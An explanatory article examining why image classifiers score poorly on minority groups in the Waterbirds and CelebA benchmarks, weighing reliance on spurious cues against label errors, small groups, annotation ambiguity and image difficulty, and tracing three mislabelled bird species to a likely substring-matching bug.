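# Why Image Classifiers Fail on Minority Groups: Causes Other Than Reliance on a Spurious Cue

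## Two benchmarks and what a low group score is taken to show

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Researchers usually judge one by its average accuracy, the share of new pictures it classifies correctly, but a high average can hide a high error rate on a particular group. A classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds with 97% accuracy may still misclassify more than a quarter of the waterbirds pictured against forest. One that detects blond hair with 96% accuracy may miss it on more than half of blond men.

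The usual explanation for a low score on a minority group is that the classifier relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds in the training images have water behind them, so a model can score well by responding to the water instead of the bird, which is the core feature, the one that defines the label. Much of the literature on this explanation relies on Waterbirds and a hair-colour task drawn from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still describes both as "widely used benchmarks".

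Reliance on a spurious cue may well explain much of the failure. But wrong labels, disputed labels, too few examples and images that are hard to classify can also lower a rare group's score, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which of these causes is responsible.

### Waterbirds and the blond-hair task

Sagawa et al. (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds to study how classifiers depend on backgrounds. They started from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of bird photographs with a species label and a pixel-level outline for each bird. They labeled seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin, tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot, Pacific loon) as "waterbirds", and every other species as a "landbird". They then cut each bird out along its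 outline and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a dataset of scenes. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class were placed on the matching background and 5% on the other.

The validation images, which researchers use to choose settings, and the test images, which they use for the final score, are split differently, with half of each class on water and half on land. A 95/5 split would have left too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group reliably. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, the even split makes choosing settings easier than it would be in practice, where the validation set would normally have the same skew as the training set.

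The CelebA benchmark uses the dataset's photographs unaltered and keeps its official split. Each face is annotated with yes-or-no attributes, of which "Blond_Hair" is the label and "Male" is the second attribute. Because the photographs were not edited, whatever links hair colour to sex comes from the photographs themselves and the people who annotated them.

In this literature, a group is the set of all images that share a class label and a value of a second attribute. Each dataset has two classes and two attribute values, and therefore four groups. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) counted the groups from the dataset metadata in *SAGE*, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the same numbers.

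| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
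| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in the first dataset, and blond men in the second. They are rare because their attribute usually goes with the other class. Some copies of Waterbirds differ from the table. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives training counts of 3,486, 184, 56 and 1,069. Its validation set is as skewed as its training set, with 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133. Two papers that report a "Waterbirds" score can therefore have tuned their models on rather different data.

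### Worst-group accuracy, standard training and Group DRO

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. For a classifier $f$, images $x$, labels $y$ and a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$, it is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy as its primary measure and reports average accuracy next to it, which is common practice. On Waterbirds, the test set is balanced but the training set is not, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. An average of 97% is therefore the accuracy expected when 95% of birds appear against the expected background.

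Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training images, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from the label:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

Every image has equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the total weight in Waterbirds, and blond men account for 0.9% in CelebA.

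Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average over images with the worst average over groups. With $n_g$ training images in group $g$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

The method keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and scales the model's update by the weight of the current images' group. This requires a group label for every training image, which records the background or sex as well as the class, whereas ERM needs only the class labels.

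### Scores from 2019 to 2026

In the first experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to convergence, starting from weights fitted to another dataset. Under ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. A wider search over training settings raised worst-group accuracy to 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA.

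Group DRO did little at first, with 76.9% on Waterbirds and the same 41.1% as ERM on CelebA. ERM had already classified the training images of the worst group almost perfectly (100.0% and 99.9%), so Group DRO had almost no training loss left to redistribute. The failure was a generalisation gap, a difference between accuracy on training images and on new images of the same group. Group DRO pulled ahead only when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly, with a strong penalty on large parameters or with early stopping. Its best worst-group scores were 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

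Those numbers are from 2019, and the best results have improved less since then than one might expect. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, which takes most Waterbirds and CelebA figures from the original papers, ERM gets 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network on images balanced across groups, gets 92.9% and 88.3%. Diffusion Driven Balancing, a 2025 method that generates extra training images, gets 93.0% and 85.8%. SAGE, which also generates images but uses no group labels, gets 89.5% and 85.7%. Group DRO's 88.9% is still the highest CelebA figure in the comparison.

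These scores are somewhat suspect as measurements. ERM scored 60.0% on Waterbirds in 2019 and 73.2% in 2026 with the same kind of network, so the details of a training run can change a score by about thirteen points. When Luo and colleagues ran a simplified version of Deep Feature Reweighting on CelebA, without the original method's repeated subsampling, they got 62.8%, far below the published 88.3%.

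### From a low score to a claim about the model

The usual inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In the training data, the cue predicts the label.
2. The model does worse on images where the cue and the label disagree.
3. Therefore the model uses the cue.

People rarely write out the inference from a low worst-group score to reliance on the background. Luo and colleagues, for instance, reason from cause to effect. They say that because most of the birds appear on matching backgrounds, a model will "inherently adopt the background (water or land) as its primary basis", which leads to a low worst-group score. Anyone who starts from the low score and concludes that the model relies on the background is reasoning from effect to cause.

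Premise 1 is well supported for Waterbirds, where the rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" labels 95% of the training images correctly. For CelebA the premise is much weaker than it sounds. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) notes that 94% of the blond-labelled images show women. But only 24% of the women in the training set are blond. By the counts in the table, the rule "women are blond, men are not" would label 55% of the training images correctly, while answering "not blond" every time would get 85% right. So the model cannot be using sex to predict hair colour in the way that it might use background to predict bird type. Sex could still influence doubtful cases. Just 2% of the men in the training set are blond, and a model that combined that fact with ambiguous evidence from the hair would lean towards "not blond" for men. This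 would be a weaker form of reliance on a cue.

Assessing premise 2 requires the accuracy on every group, not just the worst one. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports these accuracies for ERM. The pattern is very clear on Waterbirds, where accuracy is 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 73.3% for landbirds on water, compared with 96.3% and 99.3% for the two groups with matching backgrounds.

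The CelebA results only partly fit the cue explanation. Blond men score 47.2%, as it predicts. But the cue also points the wrong way for non-blond women, who score 95.1%, and the right way for blond women, who score only 89.1%. Liu and colleagues suspect label imbalance, since just 15% of the training images are labeled "blond" (and 23% of those in Waterbirds are labeled "waterbird"). One of their experiments supports this. Their method trains a model once, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on those. When they dropped the waterbirds on water from the collected images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The cue and the label agree in every dropped image, so being in a rare class seems to lower accuracy by itself.

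Now the last step. Suppose both premises hold. Reliance on the cue would produce a low score, and the score is low. That counts as evidence for reliance only to the extent that a low score would have been surprising otherwise. With $R$ for "the model relies on the cue" and $L$ for "the group's score is low", Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid L)}{P(\text{not } R \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid R)}{P(L \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}.$$

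If other causes would have lowered this group's score anyway, $P(L \mid \text{not } R)$ is high too, the first ratio on the right is close to one, and the low score is very weak evidence for $R$. The conclusion therefore also requires separate evidence that nothing else explains the failure.

These benchmarks make it hard to show that a low group score comes from reliance on a spurious cue, because the other causes tend to affect the same groups. When cue and label are strongly correlated, few images break the correlation. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that the smallest training group is generally also the one on which ERM scores worst, which could be due to the misleading cue or to the small number of images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, combine the two explanations. In their account of the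 Clever Hans effect, the model follows the cue, and it can do so because the few minority images are easy to overfit.

The success of Group DRO does not show that a low group score comes from reliance on a spurious cue either. The method shifts weight towards groups with high loss, which should help a group that suffers from a misleading cue and also a group that is merely small. One variant by Sagawa and colleagues adds a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the size of the group, so that smaller groups get more weight. The term uses no information about backgrounds, yet adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

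Researchers often infer what a trained system has learned from its failures, then use that inference to predict what it will do in untested situations. If the failures came from bad labels or from having only 56 pictures of a group, the inference is wrong, and a repair aimed at the spurious cue may not fix the actual fault.

### Other causes of a low group score

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied classes that contain unrecognised subgroups, such as the different kinds of tumour labelled "lung cancer". They proposed that a model does worse on a subgroup when the subgroup is rare, when its labels are less accurate, when its identifying features are subtle, or when it lacks a spurious correlate that is present in other cases.

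Their spurious correlate was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had one. The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. The model reached 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without, a gap that looks just like the one for waterbirds on land.

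But their result on bone and joint X-rays does too, and the suspected causes there are poor labels and subtle signs. A model trained to separate normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Rarity can't be the reason, because this was the most common of the relabelled subgroups, at 43%. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that only 60% of these cases had originally been labelled "abnormal". Images with metal hardware in the body were much rarer, at 11%, but the model's AUC on them was 0.98. In a third dataset, of hip fractures, the model detected 98.1% of all fractures and 90.0% of the subtle ones, which were also few.

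None of these examples isolates a single cause. Even for the chest drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the classifier to do better on cases with a drain partly because those cases were more numerous and had better labels. Later papers emphasise different causes from the list. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) attributes subgroup failures mainly to shortcut cues such as artefacts of a particular hospital, while *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* names low prevalence, poor labels and subtle features.

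Carried over to birds and hair, and with poor labels split in two, the list gives four rivals to the spurious cue.

- **Too few examples:** 56 training images may not be enough for a model to learn how waterbirds look against trees, even if the background never misleads it.
- **Label error:** a model that classifies the bird correctly still loses the point if the label is wrong by the dataset's own definition, and Waterbirds does have some species in the wrong class.
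- **Annotation ambiguity:** the definition may fail to settle a case, so that careful annotators label it differently, as they do with hair that one person calls blond and another light brown.
- **Intrinsic difficulty:** some images are hard to classify from the core feature alone, with no cue around to help or to mislead, and a group that happens to contain many of them will score low under any model.

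## Reliance on a spurious cue: what the claim means and what supports it

A model relies on a cue if changing the cue, with the core feature held fixed, changes the prediction. This is a claim about cause and effect. Let $x(b, s)$ be the picture of bird $b$ in front of background $s$, and let $s'$ be another background. The share of predictions that depend on the background is then

$$P\big(f(x(b, s')) \neq f(x(b, s))\big).$$

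Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calls this share the flip rate.

A correlation between a model's errors and a cue is weaker evidence that the model relies on the cue. In Alavi's CelebA experiments, men made up 27% of the blond faces that a standard model misclassified or only just got right, but only 6% of the blond faces in the validation set. The errors are clearly correlated with sex, but they would also be if blond men tended to have shorter hair than blond women, or if annotators had labelled them less consistently. The model would not need to respond to sex in either case.

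More data of the same kind would not settle it. Suppose that a picture has two features, $u$ and $v$, and that both predict the label in training. On pictures where the two disagree, anyone who takes $u$ to be the core feature will expect one label, and anyone who takes $v$ to be the core feature will expect the other. If $A_u$ and $A_v$ are a classifier's accuracies on those pictures under the two readings, then

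$$A_u + A_v = 1.$$

A classifier that scores 90% under one reading scores 10% under the other, even though the training data is the same. Alavi proves this for a simplified model and credits the general point to earlier work. To decide between the readings, a researcher needs either knowledge from outside the data or an intervention, such as pasting the bird onto a different background.

### What random assignment gives in Waterbirds

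Waterbirds contains something close to an experiment because its creators chose which background each bird went on. The published recipe sets the proportion of each class that goes on each background, and it doesn't use a bird's species, size or pose. If birds were assigned at random within each class, the waterbirds on land and the waterbirds on water are two random samples from the same set, and on average they contain the same proportion of blurred, half-hidden and mislabeled birds.

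Chance can still make the groups differ slightly in their share of hard or mislabelled birds. With 642 test images in each waterbird group, the standard error of that difference is at most 2.8 percentage points. The gaps in accuracy are far larger. Alavi trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way, and it correctly classified 95.9% of waterbirds on water and 74.1% of waterbirds on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.7% on land and 86.0% on water.

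So neither label errors nor how hard the birds themselves are to classify can explain most of either gap. Both could explain a difference between the classes, so the useful comparison is between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, rather than between the worst group and the average.

The remaining possible explanations are the background itself and the way bird and background combine. Landbirds do 13.7 points better on land than on water, which counts against the idea that forest makes every bird harder to recognise. Camouflage is harder to rule out. A gull might be hard to see against bamboo and a sparrow hard to see against the sea, which would produce the observed pattern without any misleading cue.

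Two results count against camouflage as the main cause. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes. Their measure of the difficulty that a spurious correlation adds was the same on both datasets, yet birds are unlikely to blend into streets and fields exactly as much as into lakes and forests. When Alavi retrained the network with a randomly chosen background behind every training bird, so that the background no longer predicted the label, the network scored 94.4% on waterbirds on land and 94.0% on waterbirds on water.

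Random assignment does not equalise the number of training examples. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so the network may fail on new ones because it was trained on too few examples of that combination. By the causal definition, though, a network that classifies a gull correctly over water but misclassifies the same gull among trees does rely on the background, perhaps because those examples are scarce.

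### The same bird on another background

A cue swap compares predictions for the same bird on different backgrounds, so it does not need the assumption about random assignment. Alavi kept each test bird's pixels and replaced the rest of the image with a new scene from the dataset's original four categories. The swap changed 13.1% of predictions after standard training.

That figure probably understates the effect of switching between land and water. Alavi chose the new scene's type at random, so about half of the swaps replaced land with land or water with water. If those swaps changed nothing, the rate for switches between land and water would be about 26%. The gaps within each class, averaged over all the test birds, give a lower bound of roughly 15%. The true rate should lie between these two values.

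A swap can also alter more than the type of scene. Alavi's new backgrounds had slightly different proportions from the originals, and any large edit may disturb a network. A placebo swap, which inserts another background of the same type, controls for these effects. The measure was the logit margin, the model's score for the bird's class minus its score for the other class, on the log-odds scale. Among the training images that the model classified most confidently, replacing the usual type of background lowered the margin by 8.6 to 9.1 on average, while the placebo lowered it by 1.6 to 2.3. The real swap thus typically divided the odds of the bird's class by several thousand, and the placebo divided them by five to ten.

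The placebo was needed because Alavi had selected images with extreme margins, and nearly any edit will pull an extreme margin back towards the middle. The original controls, slight changes of brightness and a slight blur, were too mild to show this. Judged against them, 10 of 30 placebo edits across three datasets passed as real effects. Alavi added the placebo after seeing the results, which weakens it as a formal test, but every real edit in the first round still had a clearly larger effect than the placebo.

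Another of Alavi's experiments shows how the background works together with other cues. For a variant of Waterbirds, Alavi stamped a watermark on the pictures that agreed with the label 90% of the time in training, while the background agreed 95% of the time. Each of the 5,794 test birds then appeared in all four combinations:

| Background | Watermark | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|
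| Matches the class | Matches the class | 99.6% |
| Contradicts the class | Matches the class | 91.9% |
| Matches the class | Contradicts the class | 97.3% |
| Contradicts the class | Contradicts the class | 66.5% |

Changing the background lowers accuracy by 7.7 points when the watermark still indicates the correct class and by 30.8 points when it doesn't. The same birds are used each time, so their labels and difficulty can't explain the drop.

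The network uses both the bird and its surroundings. When Alavi replaced the bird with one from the other class and left the surroundings alone, the margin moved by 9.3 on average, compared with 4.4 for changing the background. On a test set of such composites, where the background and watermark both still matched the old bird, the network predicted the new bird's class 58.8% of the time and the old bird's class in the remaining cases. The claim that the model looks at the background instead of the bird is therefore too strong, at least for this network.

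Bell and colleagues found that their measure of added difficulty fell when they covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise or replaced them with plain grey. Adding noise did not have this effect in versions of the dataset where background and label were already uncorrelated. This is consistent with a network that uses the background because it predicts the label.

Unchanged predictions after a cue swap are much weaker evidence against reliance than changed predictions are for it. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures carrying eight artificial marks, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. The networks ignored the animal, yet randomising any single mark changed at most 1.3% of predictions, because the other seven still determined the result. The reliance was visible in the margins but not in the share of changed predictions. Testing one cue at a time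 and counting only changed predictions can therefore miss reliance even in a model that uses nothing but cues.

Much of this comes from one paper by a single author, who discloses that AI assistants helped design, code and interpret the experiments. Most of the benchmark figures are averages over three training runs. The scores for standard training are close to the published ones, which is somewhat reassuring. The case for background reliance also does not depend on the paper's exact numbers, since Liu and colleagues had earlier reported results that show the same gaps within each class.

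### Editing apparent sex in CelebA

CelebA offers no such comparison within a class, because nobody assigned sex to the photographs. The blond women and blond men are different people in different photographs, and they may differ in hair length, headwear, make-up, lighting, and how readily an annotator called their hair blond. In Alavi's runs, standard training got 85.3% on blond women and 44.8% on blond men. This gap of 40 points is bigger than either gap in Waterbirds, but it is weaker evidence of reliance because any of those differences could contribute to it.

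An experimenter would therefore have to edit the faces, but apparent sex can't be cut out of a picture the way a bird can be cut out from its background. It is spread over the jaw, brows, skin, facial hair and usually the hairstyle, which occupies the same pixels as the hair colour that the model has to judge.

Generative editors, which redraw a picture from a written instruction, often change too much. Alavi could measure this on the bird pictures, where the outlines show whether the bird has changed. One popular editor, InstructPix2Pix, altered the bird in 79% of attempts on Waterbirds. A second model was used to reject bad edits, but the bird had changed in 64% of those it accepted. Pasting the original bird back solved that problem, but many of the accepted edits then failed to change the type of background. With faces, pasting the original hair back would also restore part of what the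 edit was meant to change.

When Alavi tested sex as a cue on CelebA, edits based on the idea that the failures "feature a man" shifted the blond score significantly. In a further check, automated judges found that 11 of 33 edits had changed the hair colour or the person's identity, so the procedure discarded the result. That seems right, because a blond classifier should respond to a change in hair colour, and the 11 bad edits may have contributed much of the shift. The checkers had initially accepted only 13% to 25% of the CelebA edits, so the usable ones are also a select group of faces.

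The claim about sex is therefore plausible but poorly tested. A clean experiment would change the face without altering any pixel of hair, and would include a placebo that redraws the face as the same sex. If the blond score fell for the faces made to look male but not for the placebo, that would be good evidence that the classifier relies on sex.

### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer of a trained network provides a different kind of evidence. An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits only those weights on group-balanced data and leaves the features frozen. Delzer and Bender point out that the method is fast and easy to implement but requires group labels.

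In Alavi's runs, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 44.8% to 89.9% on CelebA. The refit did not change the features, so the standard network already encoded enough about the bird to classify most waterbirds on land correctly, but its original last layer weighted that information badly.

The refit gets 92.9% of the waterbirds on land right, which rules out some explanations of the low scores. No new set of weights could do this if a quarter of those birds were unrecognisable or had randomly wrong labels, or if standard training had erased the information about the bird. The result doesn't rule out labelling errors that follow a pattern, such as a whole species in the wrong class, because a model can learn to reproduce them.

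Refitting on balanced groups changes several things at once, so the refit does not show that the old weights went wrong because of the background. The Waterbirds figures make it possible to separate some of these changes. Alavi also refitted the last layer, and separately retrained the whole network, on training images with randomised backgrounds and without balancing the groups.

| Training on Waterbirds | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Predictions changed by a new background |
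|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.7% | 86.0% | 74.1% | 95.9% | 13.1% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced groups | 94.2% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 8.4% |
| Last layer refitted on random backgrounds | 98.9% | 97.9% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 3.4% |
| Whole network retrained on random backgrounds | 99.1% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 94.0% | 1.5% |

The balanced refit has a higher worst-group score than the other refit, 92.2% against 87.7%, but its predictions depend on the background more than twice as often. A model can therefore have a high worst-group score and still use the cue. The waterbird gap has vanished in the balanced refit, so the remaining 8.4% may come largely from particular scenes that shift predictions in either direction, rather than from a rule that water means waterbird.

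The refit on random backgrounds nearly closes the accuracy gap between land and water backgrounds, but waterbirds still trail landbirds by about ten points on either background. Something other than the background therefore lowers accuracy on waterbirds in this refit. A likely cause is that waterbirds are rare in the training set.

Class balance matters even more on CelebA. A balanced set raises the share of blond faces from 15% to 50%, which multiplies the prior odds of "blond" by nearly six. As expected, the refitted model calls more people blond regardless of their sex. Accuracy rises from 44.8% to 91.7% on blond men and from 85.3% to 95.3% on blond women, but falls from 96.2% to 89.9% on non-blond women and from 99.4% to 91.3% on non-blond men. In the test images, the model correctly labels about 84 more blond men and 250 more blond women, and wrongly labels about 1,200 more people as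 blond.

So some of the recovery on blond men, perhaps a large part, seems to come from a lower threshold for classifying anyone as blond. In the same experiments, ShortcutProbe, a method that refits the last layer without sex labels, reached 88.3% accuracy on blond men, but its accuracy on non-blond women fell to 82.4%. Refitting alone does not help, since a last layer retrained on an ordinary, unbalanced sample of the training faces stayed at 43.5% on blond men. Measuring what balancing by sex contributes would require a comparison with a refit balanced only by class.

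The success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds may be due as much to pretraining as to anything that standard training does with skewed data. The networks in these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they could already recognise many objects before training on Waterbirds. Alavi instead trained a network from scratch on cat and dog pictures with four artificial marks. Refitting its last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.6% with balanced groups and 19.0% with randomised marks, whereas retraining the whole network on randomised marks gave 71.3%. The original network had apparently never learned to represent the animal well.

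### When the cue has the wrong name

Researchers group the CelebA faces by sex because the dataset has an attribute called "Male". It would be a coincidence if the model used that same attribute. If the model relies instead on something correlated with sex in the photographs, its accuracy on blond men will also be low, and the group scores will look as if it relied on sex.

Alavi's procedure compares captions of a model's failures with captions of its most confident successes, has language models suggest what differs, and tests the suggestions by editing pictures. In the first CelebA run, two suggestions passed every check, a beard and a sports stadium in the background. Alavi's scoring counts "beard" as a correct identification of sex, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the known problem. Taken literally, though, the finding is about beards, and the model might perform quite differently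 on a clean-shaven blond man.

Retraining on edits for these two factors gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, lower than the 43.5% from the same procedure without edits. Two further runs kept no suggestions. Alavi suspects that editing a beard also disturbs nearby hair, which would make the failure better evidence about the editor than about which cue the model uses.

Some of the candidates would not be spurious cues. If the model fails on blond men because their hair is short or because more of them wear hats, their pictures show less of the core feature, blond hair. Dim or coloured light has a similar effect because it changes how the hair looks. A model with no sensitivity to sex would still score badly on blond men, and also on women with cropped hair or hats.

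That last prediction can be used to tell the explanations apart. If the classifier relies on sex, changing the face but not the hair should change its prediction. If it relies on hair length, a blond woman's score should fall when her hair is shortened, even if her face stays the same. The difference matters in practice because a training set balanced by sex could still leave short-haired women with a high error rate, which a table with four groups would not show.

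Even in Waterbirds, swapping the background shows only that the network relies on something in the background. The swap replaces the water, the horizon, the light and any boats or branches all at once. The suggestions from Alavi's language models included sailboats, branches, bamboo and snow-covered forests as well as water and woodland. The swap doesn't establish the common claim that the network relies on water in particular, because a network that had learned to spot bamboo stems and tree trunks would give much the same results.

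Identifying the wrong cue, or only some of the cues, matters most when someone acts on that diagnosis. On the Waterbirds variant with watermarks, Alavi randomised the backgrounds in training and left the watermarks alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy on birds with a matching background and a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background had been helping to counteract the watermark. A researcher who knew only about backgrounds would have missed this drop and considered the change a complete success.

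Alternatively, researchers can look for the cue in the model's behaviour instead of guessing it beforehand. Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual explainers, programs that look for the smallest change to a picture that would reverse the model's decision. The researcher then compares the two versions, but still has to identify what the difference is. If the altered face has shorter hair, a heavier jaw and dimmer light, the researcher must again edit these one at a time to separate their effects.

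## Label errors in Waterbirds

All of these tests rely on the labels being correct. In Waterbirds, however, about one in fifteen images labelled "waterbird" shows a landbird, and a network that recognises the bird correctly is marked wrong on each of them. The backgrounds also have faults, since some already contain birds and others may not look like the land or water they are supposed to show.

### Three species in the wrong class

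Sagawa and colleagues defined waterbirds by a list of names that includes "tern". In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) tested a method that hides the parts of a picture a trained network depends on most and then trains the network for one more pass. They found that the dataset labels some landbirds as waterbirds, contrary to the definition, and attributed the errors to similar species names.

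A table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows which species these probably are. It gives a habitat, "land" or "water", for each of the 200 species in CUB, the dataset that Waterbirds takes its birds from. The species labeled "water" include the Western Meadowlark, a grassland bird; the Western Wood Pewee, which catches insects in woodland; and the Eastern Towhee, which lives in thickets. The Green-tailed Towhee, however, is labeled "land", so it seems unlikely that anyone chose these labels by considering habitat.

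A careless text search would explain all three errors:

1. The program takes a species name, such as "western meadowlark".
2. It looks for each entry on the list of waterbirds anywhere inside that name, including in the middle of a word.
3. It finds "tern" in "wes**tern**" and makes the meadowlark a waterbird.

"Eastern" contains "tern" as well. A search for whole words would have avoided the mistake.

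This explanation is inferred from the names, but it can be checked against the table. Five CUB species have "Western" or "Eastern" in their names, and all five are in the water class, as expected from the search, although the Western Grebe and the Western Gull belong there anyway. The Northern Flicker and the Northern Waterthrush are in the land class, which also fits, because "Northern" does not contain "tern". Every other species labeled "water" in the table belongs to a family on the original list. Someone who merely confused similar birds probably would not produce this pattern.

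Wang and colleagues modelled their test on Waterbirds and may have reused its classes, but the table describes their own dataset. The number of waterbird pictures gives a rough check on Waterbirds itself. Under the published definition, 43 of the CUB species are waterbirds, and the three errors would raise that to 46. CUB has 11,788 pictures, or about 59 per species, so Waterbirds should have around 2,530 waterbird pictures without the errors and 2,710 with them. It has 2,663, which is closer to the second figure. Together with *MaskTune*'s report of wrongly labelled landbirds, this count makes it very likely that the same three species are mislabelled in Waterbirds.

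### What a perfect bird classifier would score

The three mislabelled landbird species have 59 pictures each, which makes about 177 pictures, or 6.6% of all the images labelled as waterbirds in the dataset. Backgrounds were chosen independently of species, so each waterbird group should contain roughly the same share of mislabelled images. For the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, that share is about 43 images.

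Consider a classifier that identifies every species correctly and ignores the background. It would call those 43 birds landbirds, and the benchmark would count every one of these answers as an error. Its accuracy on the group would be

$$\frac{642 - 43}{642} \approx 93.3\%.$$

The exact ceiling depends on how many of the three species' pictures happened to get a land background. That number could plausibly be nine higher or lower by chance, which puts the ceiling between about 92% and 95%.

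Deep Feature Reweighting and Diffusion Driven Balancing already score very close to this, at about 93%. Progress since 2019 may therefore have been slow because there was little left to gain by recognising birds better.

But a network trained on Waterbirds can beat the ceiling, because the same species have the same wrong label in the training set. About 74 of its 1,113 waterbirds are meadowlarks, pewees and towhees. A network that learns to call these birds waterbirds has learned a false rule, and the test rewards it. Let $a$ be a network's accuracy on the real waterbirds in the group, and $r$ the share of the mislabelled landbirds that it calls waterbirds. Its score is then

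$$s = 0.933\,a + 0.067\,r.$$

The perfect classifier has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$. Only a network with $r > 0$ can score higher.

Alavi's network trained on random backgrounds seems to have classified many of the mislabelled landbirds as waterbirds, in line with their wrong labels. It averaged 94.2% over the two groups labelled as waterbirds. A network that identified every bird correctly would have scored lower, because its correct answers on the mislabelled landbirds would count as errors. The average is the better figure to use here because it doesn't depend on which background each mislabelled bird got. Even if the network recognised every real waterbird, it must have classified at least 13% of the mislabelled landbirds as waterbirds. If it recognised 97% of the real ones, which seems more realistic, the share rises to 55%.

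The same comparison is unfair to models that never trained on these labels. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, had a worst-group accuracy of 71.0% on Waterbirds when Alavi used it without further training. If its worst group is one of the two waterbird groups and it correctly classifies the three species as landbirds, its accuracy on the real waterbirds in that group is about 76%. A trained network with the same skill could score about 78% on the group by memorising the errors, almost seven points more than CLIP.

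Label errors can do more damage when researchers select the pictures that a model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues studied ways to correct individual answers from multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text. They chose CUB pictures for which two such models gave a different habitat from the one in their table, which they treated as correct. They therefore counted "land" as a wrong answer for a Western Meadowlark, and trained or prompted the model to say "water" instead.

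It is unclear how often this happened. Of the 500 corrections in their test set, 208 have "water" as the target, and in 190 of those the background shows no water. Many of these could show the three species, but probably fewer than half do. Each correction comes with a second picture of the same species, and 115 of the 208 second pictures have water in the background, which would be unusual for a pewee or a towhee.

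### What the wrong labels do in training

In the training set, the three species mainly affect landbirds on water. Because the recipe treated them as waterbirds, about 95% of their training pictures, or around 70, have water backgrounds. The training set has only 184 correctly labeled landbirds on water. So about 254 training pictures actually show a landbird on water, and about 28% of them have the wrong label. These 254 are the pictures from which a network could learn that a bird on water is not always a waterbird.

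The effect is much smaller for waterbirds on land. About four of the 56 training pictures would be mislabelled landbirds, which leaves about 52 real examples.

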